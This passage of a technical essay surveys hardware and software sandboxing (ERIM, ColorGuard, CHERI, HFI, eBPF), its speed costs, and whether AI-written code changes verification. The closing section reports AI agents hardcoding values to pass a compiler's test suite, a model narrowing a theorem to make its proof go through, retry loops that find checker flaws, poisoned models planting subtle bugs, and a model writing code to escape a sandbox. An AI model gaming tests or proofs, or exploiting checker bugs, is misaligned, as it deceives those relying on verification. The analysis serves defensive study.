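4. A test confirms that the memory really is closed, and ends the program if it isn't.

The test in step 4 catches an attacker who bypasses the gate's choice of closing value by jumping directly to the second WRPKRU with a different value in the register it reads.

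ERIM's scanner accepts a WRPKRU only if a permitted entry point or this exact test follows it. It applies a similar rule to XRSTOR, another instruction that can change PKRU. The scanner looks for both instructions at every byte position, so it doesn't have to work out where instructions begin. Native Client's validator had to decode every x86 instruction correctly, and some of its worst bugs came from failing to do so. Because ERIM's scan covers every byte position, the untrusted code may also jump anywhere, so ERIM needs neither bundles nor masked jumps.

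The forbidden bytes can also appear by accident. WRPKRU is encoded as 0f 01 ef, and an instruction that adds 0x00ef010f to a register contains the same three bytes, because x86 stores the lowest byte of a number first. A rewriting tool can replace that instruction with two additions, of 0x00ef010e and then 1. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues searched 204,370 programs from five Linux distributions and found 1,213 occurrences of the two instructions. A standard disassembler could handle 1,023 of these, and their tool rewrote all of those.

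ERIM must also scan any code that the process adds later, so it intercepts requests to make memory executable. It relies on the kernel to never leave a page both writable and executable. Native Client relied on the same property for its checked code, and Dowd and Hawkes found a way to violate it.

The scan takes about 3.5 to 6.2 microseconds for each 4 KB page. A call through the gate takes 55 to 80 cycles more than an ordinary call, which is less than the simplest system call takes. In the NGINX web server, ERIM protected the keys for individual connections. This required more than a million switches a second at the highest load and reduced throughput by no more than about 5%.

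Chip designers could remove the need for most of this scanning. *Efficient Sealable Protection Keys for RISC-V* (2020) describes a prototype processor that supports 1,024 separate domains and allows the permission-changing instruction only within a chosen range of addresses. *Friend or Foe Inside?* (2023) recommends that Intel and AMD adopt a similar improvement, which would make most of the extra software unnecessary.

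### More sandboxes in Wasmtime

Sixteen labels are far too few for an edge provider to give each customer its own. ColorGuard, the other half of the 2025 work by Narayan and colleagues, avoids this limit by using the labels to replace guard regions.

A WebAssembly memory normally reserves 8 GB of addresses but leaves most of them empty. ColorGuard instead packs memories together. For example, it can place eight 1 GB memories side by side, labelled 1 to 8, and then start again at label 1. A module can only address locations less than 8 GB past the start of its own memory, so any access beyond that memory reaches a different label and causes a fault. Before running a module, Wasmtime allows access only to memory with that module's label and to memory with the default label, which the runtime uses for its own memory.

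In a test with 408 MB memories, ColorGuard raised the number that fitted in one process from 14,582 to 218,716. Entering or leaving a module took about 44 cycles longer. In simulated server workloads, one process with ColorGuard handled up to 29% more work than 15 ordinary processes.

Wasmtime, which has adopted ColorGuard, needs no scanner because its compiler never produces WRPKRU in a module's code. This leaves the compiler in the trusted base, along with the code that lays out the memories. A formal proof of the layout code exposed an addition that handled overflow incorrectly and four missing input checks, none of which ordinary review and fuzzing had found.

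Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2025) describes TME-Box, another way around the limit. TME-Box uses an Intel feature designed for virtual machines to give each sandbox its own memory encryption key. But the compiler must add instructions that make each sandbox use the right key, so the hardware again depends on software.

### Memory tagging and eBPF

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension works on much smaller pieces of memory than protection keys do. It assigns a four-bit tag to each 16-byte block and stores another tag in the unused upper bits of each pointer. If the two tags differ, the processor can stop the access. *Cryptographic Least Privilege Enforcement* notes that with only 16 possible tags, unrelated objects may share one by chance, so some errors go undetected.

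*SafeBPF* uses tags as a second barrier behind the eBPF verifier. The kernel copies the data an eBPF program needs into a sandbox and gives the sandbox one tag and the rest of kernel memory another. If the verifier wrongly accepts an out-of-bounds access, the tags don't match and SafeBPF halts the whole kernel. An attacker can still crash the machine but can't take it over this way.

A second version of SafeBPF masks addresses instead, as the 1993 method did. Both versions are separate from the verifier and the just-in-time compiler, so a mistake in the verifier or compiler shouldn't let a program reach the kernel's memory. SafeBPF stopped all seven published exploits its designers tried. But it still relies on the verifier to check calls to helper functions, and it doesn't protect kernel objects that a program obtains through those calls.

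Web servers ran up to 4% slower with SafeBPF. Its designers had no suitable machine with memory tagging, so they tested its security in an emulator and estimated its speed on an Apple computer, replacing each tag lookup with an ordinary memory read. Access checks were 45% to 73% faster with tags than with masks, but this hardly affected the servers because they spend little of their time running eBPF programs.

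A program that can add any 64-bit number to a pointer could presumably change the pointer's tag, a weakness that masks don't have. In ColorGuard's experimental version for memory tagging, the WebAssembly compiler has to set the tag bits. On a Google Pixel phone, that version took 2,182 microseconds to prepare a 64 KB memory instead of 79, because Linux had no fast way for an ordinary program to tag a large area.

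Tagging doesn't solve V8's main problem either. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* explains that tagging doesn't address logic errors in the code a just-in-time compiler produces. Google therefore built V8's heap sandbox in software.

### CHERI

CHERI, developed by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, puts the limits into the pointers. On a 64-bit machine, a CHERI pointer, or capability, is 128 bits long and contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. An extra bit, which programs can't set directly, marks the capability as valid. If a program overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears that bit and the pointer stops working. A program can make a new capability from an old one, but it can't widen the bounds or add permissions.

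A CHERI compartment is code that starts with a limited set of capabilities. Suppose a browser gives an image decoder access to a 40,000-byte buffer and to the decoder's own code and data. The decoder can't write past the end of the buffer, whatever instructions it contains, so no checker has to inspect them. To call another compartment, the decoder uses a sealed pair of capabilities, one for code and one for data. It can't alter them or use them to access memory while they are sealed. The call unseals both and enters the other compartment at a fixed point.

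Bounds on pointers also help at the host interface. If a hostile decoder reports a false length, as in the earlier example, the processor stops the browser's copy at the end of the buffer, provided the browser's own code also uses capabilities.

However, CHERI requires changes to the processor, operating system and compiler. *Going beyond the Limits of SFI* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2023) adds that CHERI's longer pointers take up more memory and cache, which slows programs. Arm began distributing Morello, a prototype board with a CHERI processor, in 2022, but only for research. Microsoft's version, CHERIoT, is designed for small embedded chips, so a browser maker can't rely on its users having either.

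### Hardware-assisted Fault Isolation

The same 2023 paper proposes a smaller change, Hardware-assisted Fault Isolation (HFI). The processor gets ten region registers, which describe the code and data that the current sandbox may use. Six of them apply to ordinary instructions. The processor compares the upper bits of each address with a fixed pattern, much as the 1993 method did, but it stops the program on a stray access instead of redirecting the access. A new instruction, hmov, uses the other four registers. It adds an offset to the start of a chosen region and stops the program if the result is out of bounds.

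HFI has two modes. Native mode runs unmodified machine code, locks the region registers and sends every system call to the host's runtime, so nothing has to check the code beforehand. Hybrid mode, which is for WebAssembly and similar systems, lets the code change its own regions and call the operating system directly. This makes some operations faster, but the host must trust the compiler or check its output.

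The processor stores only the regions of the sandbox it is running, so HFI sets no limit on the number of sandboxes. In one test, Wasmtime could create 256,000 of them, each with 1 GB of memory, in a single process. Growing one memory to 4 GB in steps of 64 KB took 0.37 seconds with HFI, down from 10.92, because the runtime updated a register instead of calling the kernel. On standard benchmarks, WebAssembly ran about 3% faster with HFI than with guard regions, and JPEG decoding in Firefox ran 14% to 37% faster.

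HFI also checks the memory accesses a processor makes after a wrong guess, before they can bring forbidden data into the cache. For four server workloads, this protection added at most 2% to the response time of the slowest requests, compared with up to 42% for Swivel. But hostile code can still influence the processor's guesses when it runs other programs.

Narayan and colleagues obtained these results by simulating the processor and by imitating the new instructions with existing ones. The two methods agreed to within 8% on small programs. They consulted architects at a major chip maker to keep the design small, but in 2025 several of the researchers still described HFI as a proposal.

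### Does the trusted base shrink?

| | What software must still get right | Switching cost | Sandboxes in one process | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault isolation | Masks, which a checker confirms | Close to a function call | Up to about 65,000 in Lightweight Fault Isolation | Ordinary processors, with rules for each type |
| Protection keys with ERIM | Every instruction that can change permissions | 55–80 cycles more than a function call | At most 16 | Many Intel and AMD chips |
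| Memory tagging | The tags in memory and pointers | Depends on how the host changes tags | 16 tags, though distant sandboxes can share one | Some Arm chips |
| CHERI | Which capabilities each compartment receives | A protected call, plus saving and clearing registers | No fixed limit | Research boards and designs for embedded chips |
| HFI | The regions, plus the compiler or a checker in hybrid mode | About 30–60 extra cycles to block wrong guesses | No fixed limit | Simulation |

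The case for hardware is strongest for CHERI and HFI's native mode, because they confine code without needing a compiler or checker to analyze it. A host already trusts the processor to execute masks and jumps correctly. HFI adds a few comparisons and some registers to the processor, which is much less to trust than all of Cranelift. Even ERIM, which still needs a scanner, avoids the hardest part of checking x86 code.

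The opposing argument is that the instructions for confining memory are only a small part of an isolation system. SafeBPF's code supports this. The software masking version has 348 lines of its own and the hardware tagging version has 80, but they share another 1,361 lines that create sandboxes, copy data and handle calls. Switching from masking to tagging therefore cuts the total by about 16%. A processor also can't detect whether the host has given a module access to the wrong file.

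Hardware is also harder to repair than software. Wasmtime's developers can fix a compiler flaw with a new release, and Google could change its validator to ban an instruction when Rowhammer was discovered. Chip makers can change some behaviour with a microcode update, but they can't add labels or redesign a register in a processor they have already sold. ERIM needs a scanner to make up for such a register design in software.

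Hardware shrinks the trusted base when it replaces an optimising compiler or a complex checker, as HFI's native mode would. Most of the trusted base remains when hardware only speeds up a check that the compiler must still set up correctly, as Segue does. For a host running untrusted code on today's machines, the practical choice is still software isolation, with protection keys or segment registers to reduce its overhead.

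## What does the confinement cost in speed, and did the cost decide what was adopted?

Software confinement adds four kinds of overhead. The host must check the program before running it, the inserted instructions take time to execute, the code is larger, and each call into or out of the sandbox takes longer than an ordinary call. The check hardly matters for a game that computes for an hour, but a font library that the browser calls thousands of times for one page may spend most of its time entering and leaving the sandbox.

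### The check before the program starts

Native Client's validator checked 30 MB of code a second, so it needed about an eighth of a second for a 3.6 MB program such as the C compiler in the SPEC2000 benchmarks. Most people in 2009 took much longer than that to download a program of that size. A WebAssembly host also has to compile the program, which usually takes longer than validating it. The eBPF verifier may analyse a million instructions, but it does so once for a program that may then run for months.

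### Masks, padding and code size

Yee and colleagues compiled SPEC2000, a standard set of demanding programs, with Native Client's compiler and ran the results as ordinary Linux programs. The figures therefore leave out Native Client's runtime and its outer sandbox. The programs took just under 5% longer on average, and 13% longer at worst:

| Program | Ordinary build | With 32-byte alignment | With alignment and masked jumps | Extra time | Extra code |
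|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| perlbmk (Perl interpreter) | 94.0 s | 99.3 s | 106 s | 13% | 50.2% |
| crafty (chess) | 113 s | 124 s | 127 s | 12% | 17.5% |
| gcc (C compiler) | 52.3 s | 54.7 s | 57.0 s | 9.0% | 57.5% |
| mcf (vehicle scheduling) | 65.7 s | 65.7 s | 66.2 s | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Most of crafty's extra 14 seconds came from alignment. The padding that keeps instructions inside their bundles makes a program larger, so less of it fits in the processor's instruction cache. While crafty ran, instruction fetch was stalled for 83% of cycles, up from 49%. Padding also accounts for nearly all of gcc's growth from 2,316 to 3,646 KB.

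*The Effect of Instruction Padding on SFI Overhead* (Emamdoost and McCamant, 2018) reports that some of this padding is unnecessary. An instruction can safely cross a bundle boundary if the bytes after the boundary also form permitted instructions. The validator then has to read the code again from each boundary until it reaches instructions it has already checked. Leaving out the unnecessary padding made 32-bit Native Client programs 4.8% faster on SPEC2000 and 8.6% faster on the larger programs of SPEC2006, measured on a 3.4 GHz Core i7.

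How much masks slow a program depends on the processor. Sehr and colleagues report average slowdowns of about 5% on an ARM Cortex-A9 and just under 7% on a 64-bit Intel Core 2. The Core 2 can run a mask alongside unrelated instructions, but the cheaper Atom 330 runs instructions strictly in order. The average slowdown for six of the programs was 18.5% on the Atom, compared with 6.9% on the Core 2. ARM code grew by about 20%, with half of the growth from padding and half from inserted instructions.

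Lightweight Fault Isolation needs no bundles on ARM. Yedidia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 6.9% for the newer SPEC 2017 programs on an Apple M2, or 1.6% with reads left unconfined. Decoding audio on a Pixel 9 phone took 10.8% longer with full confinement. For the x86-64 version, which uses bundles, Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues report slowdowns of 7.9% on an Intel i7-13700K and 7.1% on an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X in *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) Target for x86-64*. Confining only jumps slowed programs by 3.2% and 4.3%, including the overhead of the bundles. This version pads bundles with prefix bytes that the processor discards early, instead of instructions that do nothing, which reduces the slowdown by one or two percentage points.

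### Why the percentages can't be ranked

WebAssembly's published figures are higher and vary much more. *Not So Fast* (2019) found that SPEC programs took 1.45 times as long as native code in Firefox and 1.55 times as long in Chrome, with a worst case of 2.5. Two newer papers give lower figures, but they used PolyBench, a set of small numerical routines, so they don't show that WebAssembly has improved by that much since 2019. *Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD* (2026) cites slowdowns of at most 20% on x86-64 and 35% on ARM for the faster runtimes. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), the WAMR runtime was 24% slower than native code on Linux. Interpreters can be much slower. *WebAssembly on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2025) reports that sorting 100 numbers on an ESP32-C6 microcontroller took 6,358 microseconds in the Wasm3 interpreter and 578 natively.

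The measured slowdown depends on the baseline, even for one system on one machine. Native Client's 64-bit version used 64-bit instructions but 32-bit pointers. No standard compiler offered that combination, so Sehr and colleagues compared the sandbox with ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit builds. The mcf benchmark took 60.3 seconds in the sandbox, which was 1% longer than the 32-bit build (59.5 seconds) but 43% less time than the 64-bit build (105 seconds), probably because the 64-bit build's larger pointers filled the data cache. Across all the programs, the average slowdown was 5% against 32-bit builds, 7% against 64-bit builds, and 15% against whichever build was faster for each program.

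The systems also confine different things. Sehr and colleagues left reads alone, while WebAssembly confines them. A fair comparison needs the same programs, machine and baseline, and the 2024 tests of Lightweight Fault Isolation come close. They used seven SPEC 2017 programs, all compiled in advance:

| Average slowdown against native code | Google cloud server (ARM) | Apple M1 laptop |
|---|---|---|
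| Wasmtime | 47% | 67% |
| WAMR | 22% | 18% |
| Lightweight Fault Isolation | 7% | 6% |

Part of the gap between the two WebAssembly runtimes comes from their compilers. *Debugging Performance Issues in WebAssembly Runtimes via Mutation-based Inference* (2026) explains that Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift, performs only some basic optimisations compared with LLVM, which WAMR used in these tests. WAMR also let LLVM delete memory accesses whose results the program never used, even if WebAssembly required them to trap. In wasm2c, another LLVM-based system, allowing these deletions cut the slowdown on the M1 from 38% to 21%. WebAssembly's exact rules about traps therefore slow programs down in themselves, and masking avoids this slowdown.

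### Crossing the boundary

A call from a Native Client module to its runtime took 156 nanoseconds on a 2.4 GHz Core 2 under Linux, slightly more than the 138 nanoseconds a simple system call took. The runtime had to reset the segment registers and switch stacks each time.

*Isolation Without Taxation* (Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) explains why most systems save, clear and restore registers at every crossing between an application and a sandboxed library, whether or not the library is well behaved. By convention, a function must restore certain registers before it returns, but a hostile library could break that convention. If Firefox kept the address of the screen's memory in one of these registers while it called a font library, the library could leave a different address there, and Firefox would then copy pixels to a place the attacker chose. Other registers might hold secrets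 the library could read.

Correctly compiled WebAssembly functions already restore these registers, return to their callers and never read a register they haven't set. Kolosick and colleagues therefore replaced the elaborate crossing with a plain function call, and extended VeriWasm to check the machine code for these properties. In Firefox, images rendered up to 29.7% faster and fonts 10% faster. They report that slow crossings had kept Mozilla from shipping its sandboxed font library, and that this change allowed it to ship. They also built a system for 32-bit x86 that handled images and fonts faster than a hypothetical system with the old crossings and no memory-protection overhead.

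Switching between processes takes far longer than switching between sandboxes. On the M1, exchanging a byte through a pipe took 46 nanoseconds between two Lightweight Fault Isolation sandboxes and 1,504 between two Linux processes. If code runs 6.4% slower inside the sandbox, that saving is used up once a call does about 23 microseconds of work. By this rough estimate, a separate process is fine for decoding a whole film, but a sandbox in the same process is better for drawing one letter at a time. Android runs its media codecs in a separate process, which Yedidia and colleagues say adds about 50% overhead to encoding audio.

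### Why other browsers declined Native Client

If speed had decided the matter, browsers would have adopted Native Client. Greg Morrisett told The Register in 2011 that its overhead of about 5% gave it a significant advantage over JavaScript. But Mozilla's vice president of products, Jay Sullivan, objected that native apps were "little black boxes in a webpage", according to The Register's *Opera shrugs off Google Native Client* (2010). He wanted programs that the rest of the page could inspect, link to and combine with other things. Opera preferred a small set of tools that worked on as many machines as possible. Mozilla also thought JavaScript was catching up. Its JavaScript version of Google's photo-editing demonstration ran at about 7 frames a second, compared with Native Client's 15.

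Austin (2011), in *Mozilla's Rejection of NativeClient Hurts the Open Web*, replied that insisting on JavaScript would leave the web permanently behind native applications. He answered the objection that Native Client tied the web to x86 processors by saying that a portable version was on its way.

Google made that version, PNaCl, available to web pages in 2013. Developers shipped LLVM's intermediate code, which Chrome translated into machine code for the user's processor. A commenter on O'Callahan's *Blink, PNaCl, And Standards* (2013) pointed out that the translator ran in the sandbox and that the validator checked its output. PNaCl thus made programs portable without adding a compiler to the trusted base, whereas WebAssembly later did add one.

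Robert O'Callahan of Mozilla had other objections. Nobody had proposed a standard for PNaCl or for Pepper, the interface its programs used for graphics and other services, so another browser maker would have had to adopt Chrome's code or reverse-engineer it. Pepper also duplicated services that web pages already had. Peter Kasting, a Chromium developer, thought it reasonable to let the public try PNaCl first and standardise it if it proved useful. O'Callahan answered that once websites depended on PNaCl, a standard would amount to a description of every quirk in Chrome.

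Mozilla's alternative was asm.js, a restricted form of JavaScript that compilers could generate from C. For example, the expression `d | 0` leaves a 32-bit integer unchanged but tells the browser that `d` is a 32-bit integer. Firefox could compile such code especially well, and other browsers could run it as ordinary JavaScript. One reader accused Mozilla of hypocrisy because only Mozilla employees were listed on the specification. But pages using asm.js still worked in browsers that ignored it, so Mozilla's unilateral step was much less risky for the web than Google's.

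### The withdrawal

Google gave up on PNaCl in May 2017. *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!* (Nelson, 2017) said that PNaCl had worked well in Chrome but not across browsers, and that few people used it. By October all the major browsers supported WebAssembly, according to Slashdot's *All Major Browsers Now Support WebAssembly*. Google first planned to remove PNaCl from ordinary web pages in early 2018, then postponed the removal to the second quarter of 2019 (Chromium, *WebAssembly Migration Guide*).

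Other uses lasted longer. Dunk (2023), in *PSA*, announced the end of Native Client for browser extensions outside ChromeOS that September. According to the release notes from ChromeOS (2025), the January 2025 version was the last to support it on consumer devices, and the July version was the last for schools and businesses. Some of those organisations could keep it until April 2026.

Agreement among browser makers probably mattered most for adoption. Native Client was fast in 2009 and portable by 2013, yet it never spread beyond Chrome. That helps explain the low usage Google cited, since a developer who wrote for PNaCl still needed another version for users of other browsers.

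Ease of implementation also mattered, but mainly to browser makers. Application developers had little trouble with Native Client. Yee and colleagues, for example, ported an 11,000-line video decoder to it by adding about 20 lines. But a competing browser would have needed PNaCl's translator and the entire Pepper plug-in interface, whereas WebAssembly could reuse the browser's JavaScript engine.

WebAssembly still had to be fast enough for games and video editing before browser makers could settle on it. It met that minimum, even if it was slower than Native Client, and beyond that point running everywhere mattered more than extra speed.

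### Users with different priorities

A host that chooses and compiles its own libraries doesn't need other companies to agree, and speed matters more in that case. Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues report that Android teams already use Lightweight Fault Isolation and that Firefox's developers are considering it because of WebAssembly's limits on speed and compatibility. For instance, WebAssembly can't run hand-written assembly, which fast video decoders contain in large amounts. To support x86-64, the group has asked the LLVM project to restore instruction bundles, which it removed in July 2025 partly because Native Client was obsolete.

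Edge platforms accept WebAssembly's slower code because it is portable and because they run many short programs. If a request needs one millisecond of computing, a 50% slowdown adds half a millisecond, and starting a new process for the request might well take longer than that. Programs that handle a lot of network traffic gain less, because every call to the host goes through the runtime, which may also have to copy each arriving packet into the module's memory.

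eBPF's users avoid most of these costs by running inside the kernel. At a million packets a second, a processor core has 1,000 nanoseconds for each packet, less than the single exchange between processes on the M1. An eBPF program handles the packet where it arrives, with almost no inserted checks. Its users pay mainly in programming time, when the verifier rejects safe code. Yedidia (2026), in *Kage*, describes an experiment that accepts some slowdown instead, confining whole Linux device drivers inside the kernel with Lightweight Fault Isolation.

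## Does it matter that the code was written by an AI model?

Designers built these checkers for code from strangers, and language models now write a growing share of new code. An engineer reviewing a colleague's code can consider the colleague's skill and honesty, but both are hard to judge in a model. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, adds that an attacker who tampered with a model's training data could make it plant flaws too subtle for reviewers to find. De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, the program that checked Keel's proofs.

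A checker's decision depends only on the code. If a required mask is missing, Native Client's validator rejects the module, whatever its producer knew or intended. With a sound checker, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the code. But real checkers wrongly accept some unsafe programs, and a model can submit far more programs than a person can, so it has more chances to get one accepted.

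### Trying until something passes

A model working as an agent typically writes a program, submits it, reads the error message and tries again until the checker accepts. This loop also ends if the checker wrongly accepts an unsafe program, so repeated attempts amount to a search for the checker's mistakes, even if nobody intends that.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one unsafe candidate in 10,000, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one false acceptance in n unsafe candidates is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n:

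| Unsafe candidates | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

False rejections make this worse, because each one leads to another try. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of producing a safe program that passes and a 0.01% chance of producing an unsafe one that passes. About one accepted program in 101 is then unsafe. If the checker rejects every safe version the producer can write, the loop can end only with a false acceptance.

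Real tries are not independent. A checker gives the same answer for the same bytes, so resubmitting an unchanged program achieves nothing. A false acceptance also depends on a particular feature of the program. CVE-2026-31413, for example, affected only eBPF programs that combined a register holding 0 or −1 with a constant in a certain way. Whether and how soon a model triggers this flaw therefore depends on how often it writes such code, not only on how many programs it submits.

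Suppose one model in 100 has a habit that triggers a flaw in the checker. The checker wrongly accepts one in 100 of that model's unsafe programs, and none from the other 99 models. The average is still one in 10,000. But a model picked at random has only about a 1% chance of any false acceptance in 10,000 tries, compared with 63% if every model had the average rate. The model with the habit would get about 100 false acceptances in the same number of tries.

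Error messages also make each attempt depend on the last. The eBPF verifier's log lists what it has inferred about every register, which helps a programmer repair a safe program but would also help an attacker find a register whose range of values is wrong. The language-model search of Wasmtime found nothing new after its second week, so more attempts of the same kind had stopped helping. Even so, two more sandbox escapes became known in October.

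A second checker helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If each wrongly accepts one unsafe program in 10,000, both accept only one in 100 million. Dasu and colleagues make a similar argument for Heimdall, which has the Rust compiler check a program's source before the kernel's verifier checks the bytecode. The compiler and the verifier work on different forms of the program, so they are less likely to share a mistake.

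### Models that write eBPF programs

The eBPF verifier's final error message names the instruction where the check failed, which may be a long way from the cause. Zheng and colleagues built bpfix, a tool that searches the whole log for the point where a register lost a property the program later needed. In one program, a pointer into a network packet passes a bounds check, but the compiler has merged two branches, and the verifier treats one copy of the pointer as the plain number 40. The verifier reports an error only when the program reads through that copy. bpfix identifies the change from pointer to number and suggests deriving the pointer again.

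In their study of July 2026, Zheng and colleagues gave language models 75 rejected programs to repair, with either the verifier's log or bpfix's diagnosis. A repair counted only if the verifier accepted it and it then passed tests of its behaviour and of its source code. The results for the first attempt by Qwen3.6 27B, a mid-sized open model, were:

| | With the verifier's log | With bpfix's diagnosis |
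|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 3 | 1 |
| Verifier rejected it | 19 | 10 |
| Verifier accepted it, but it failed a later test | 31 | 26 |
| Repaired | 22 | 38 |

One more attempt, with information about the failure, raised the totals to 30 and 44. A model with only 3 billion parameters repaired eight programs with bpfix and none with the log. Nobody has to trust bpfix, since the verifier still checks every repair. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, which would probably do better.

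When Qwen was given only the log, the verifier accepted 53 of its programs, and 31 of those were wrong. A program can do the wrong job without harming the kernel, so these aren't necessarily false acceptances. But a producer that stopped as soon as the verifier accepted its program would have delivered more wrong programs than right ones.

Heimdall could test a model's translations more strictly because it could compare them with the original program. A newly written program has no original to compare with, and Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that without a specification (a precise statement of what the program should do), they can't tell whether the program does what its author intended.

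If a host runs a model's code in WebAssembly, the model has few rejections to work around, and the greater risk is a flaw in the compiler. A model doing an ordinary job is unlikely to write the enormous functions that trigger some flaws in the Cranelift compiler, but a model told to escape the sandbox could write them deliberately.

### Proofs that models write

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann expects AI to make such proofs common.

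Cai and colleagues set Keel's goals, designed it and decided which theorems to prove. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon then helped write the checker, its C version and the proofs. Lean checked every proof, so nobody has to trust the models' reasoning or read the tens of thousands of lines of proof.

Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones and from a few axioms, so the theorem is true as written, but Lean can't check whether it is the theorem people need. For example, a checker that rejected every certificate would also satisfy Keel's soundness theorem, which only rules out false acceptances. Cai and colleagues therefore also ran Keel on 1,891 certificates and confirmed that it accepted every valid one that the old checker accepted, and 16 more.

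People also had to judge the descriptions of C and of the kernel's functions that the theorem assumes. The AI tools helped write the 268-line program that prints Keel as ordinary C. This program is unproved, so the trusted base includes some model-written code, but it is short enough for a person to read closely.

A specification can easily leave something out. De Moura reports that Claude translated the widely used compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem applied only to data under one gigabyte, a limit Claude had chosen to make its proof work. A version in slides from Lean (2026) lets the caller set the limit instead. Even without a limit, the theorem would hold if compression and decompression both returned their input unchanged, so the library's ordinary tests were still necessary.

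In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kirancodes describes setting another Claude agent to attack this library. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did crash the unverified part that reads ZIP archives. It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program relies on. A 156-byte file could list its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes long. When the runtime added 24 bytes for a header, the sum wrapped round to 23, so it allocated far too little memory.

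De Moura argues that a program can be fitted to its tests but "a proof cannot be gamed". One example is a C compiler, written by AI agents, that contained fixed values chosen to pass its test suite. The argument holds only if the proof checker is sound, and the eBPF checker that Keel replaces accepted forged certificates. Lean has had soundness bugs too. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) demonstrates that Lean accepted a proof of 0 = 1, and *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows Lean marking a bogus proof as checked. A model that keeps submitting proofs until one passes could in principle exploit such a flaw by chance. Lean users can reduce the risk by checking a proof with several independently written checkers.

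### Can people state what they want?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof-carrying code to programs written by powerful AI systems. The AI would supply a proof with each program, and hardware would refuse to run a program without one. Because a proof's validity does not depend on the AI's goals, people could use programs from a system they did not trust. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them notice omissions.

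*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) applies the same idea to an AI system's effects on the world. A world model predicts what the system's output will do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the predicted effects against the specification. The corresponding parts of software fault isolation are a model of the processor, a policy and a checker.

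The confinement policy is one sentence about addresses, and the processor's manual defines every term in it. "Harmful" advice from a chatbot is much harder to define, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work well until an AI system starts optimising for it.

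Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proved guarantee holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, that lower bound falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps.

#### The argument over DNA machines

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that machines which make DNA should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, took such a proof to require predicting whether a sequence would hurt someone. He pointed out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said the proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

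Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on such guarantees, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a comment below the article, Omohundro explained that the machine would only have to keep to a list of sequences approved by, for instance, a biosafety board. Ammann suggested a test somewhere between the list and a full prediction:

| What the machine must establish | Can anyone state it precisely? | What remains difficult |
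|---|---|---|
| The sequence will harm nobody | No | Predicting its effects on a whole body |
| None of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell | Perhaps | Modelling the proteins, and accepting that the test rejects some useful gene therapies |
| The sequence is on the approved list | Yes | Choosing the list |

The list is as easy to check as a WebAssembly module's list of permitted functions. But the proof then doesn't show whether the board chose well, which was the hard part of the original problem. Hatfield-Dodds objects to the whole approach on these grounds, arguing that a world model and a specification move the problem without solving it. He likes the idea of AI writing verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

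Ammann replies that a world model can be cautious without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, much as the eBPF verifier establishes only that a number is between 0 and 7. A monitor could detect departures from the model and switch to a simpler backup system. Ammann accepts that ordinary language is too open-ended for this method, and recommends using it in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains.

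Hatfield-Dodds objected that supporters point to narrow, well-understood systems when asked whether the method is feasible, but to advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. The objection seems fair, because a guarantee for a grid controller doesn't extend to a general assistant that talks to people. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical.

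By May 2026 Ammann's programme had changed direction. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on checking powerful AI this way has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because many software properties are nearly as easy to state as memory confinement. De Moura points out that a slow but obviously correct program can even serve as the specification for a fast one.

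Security properties still need to be specified carefully. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a system could meet that specification and still let the thief in.
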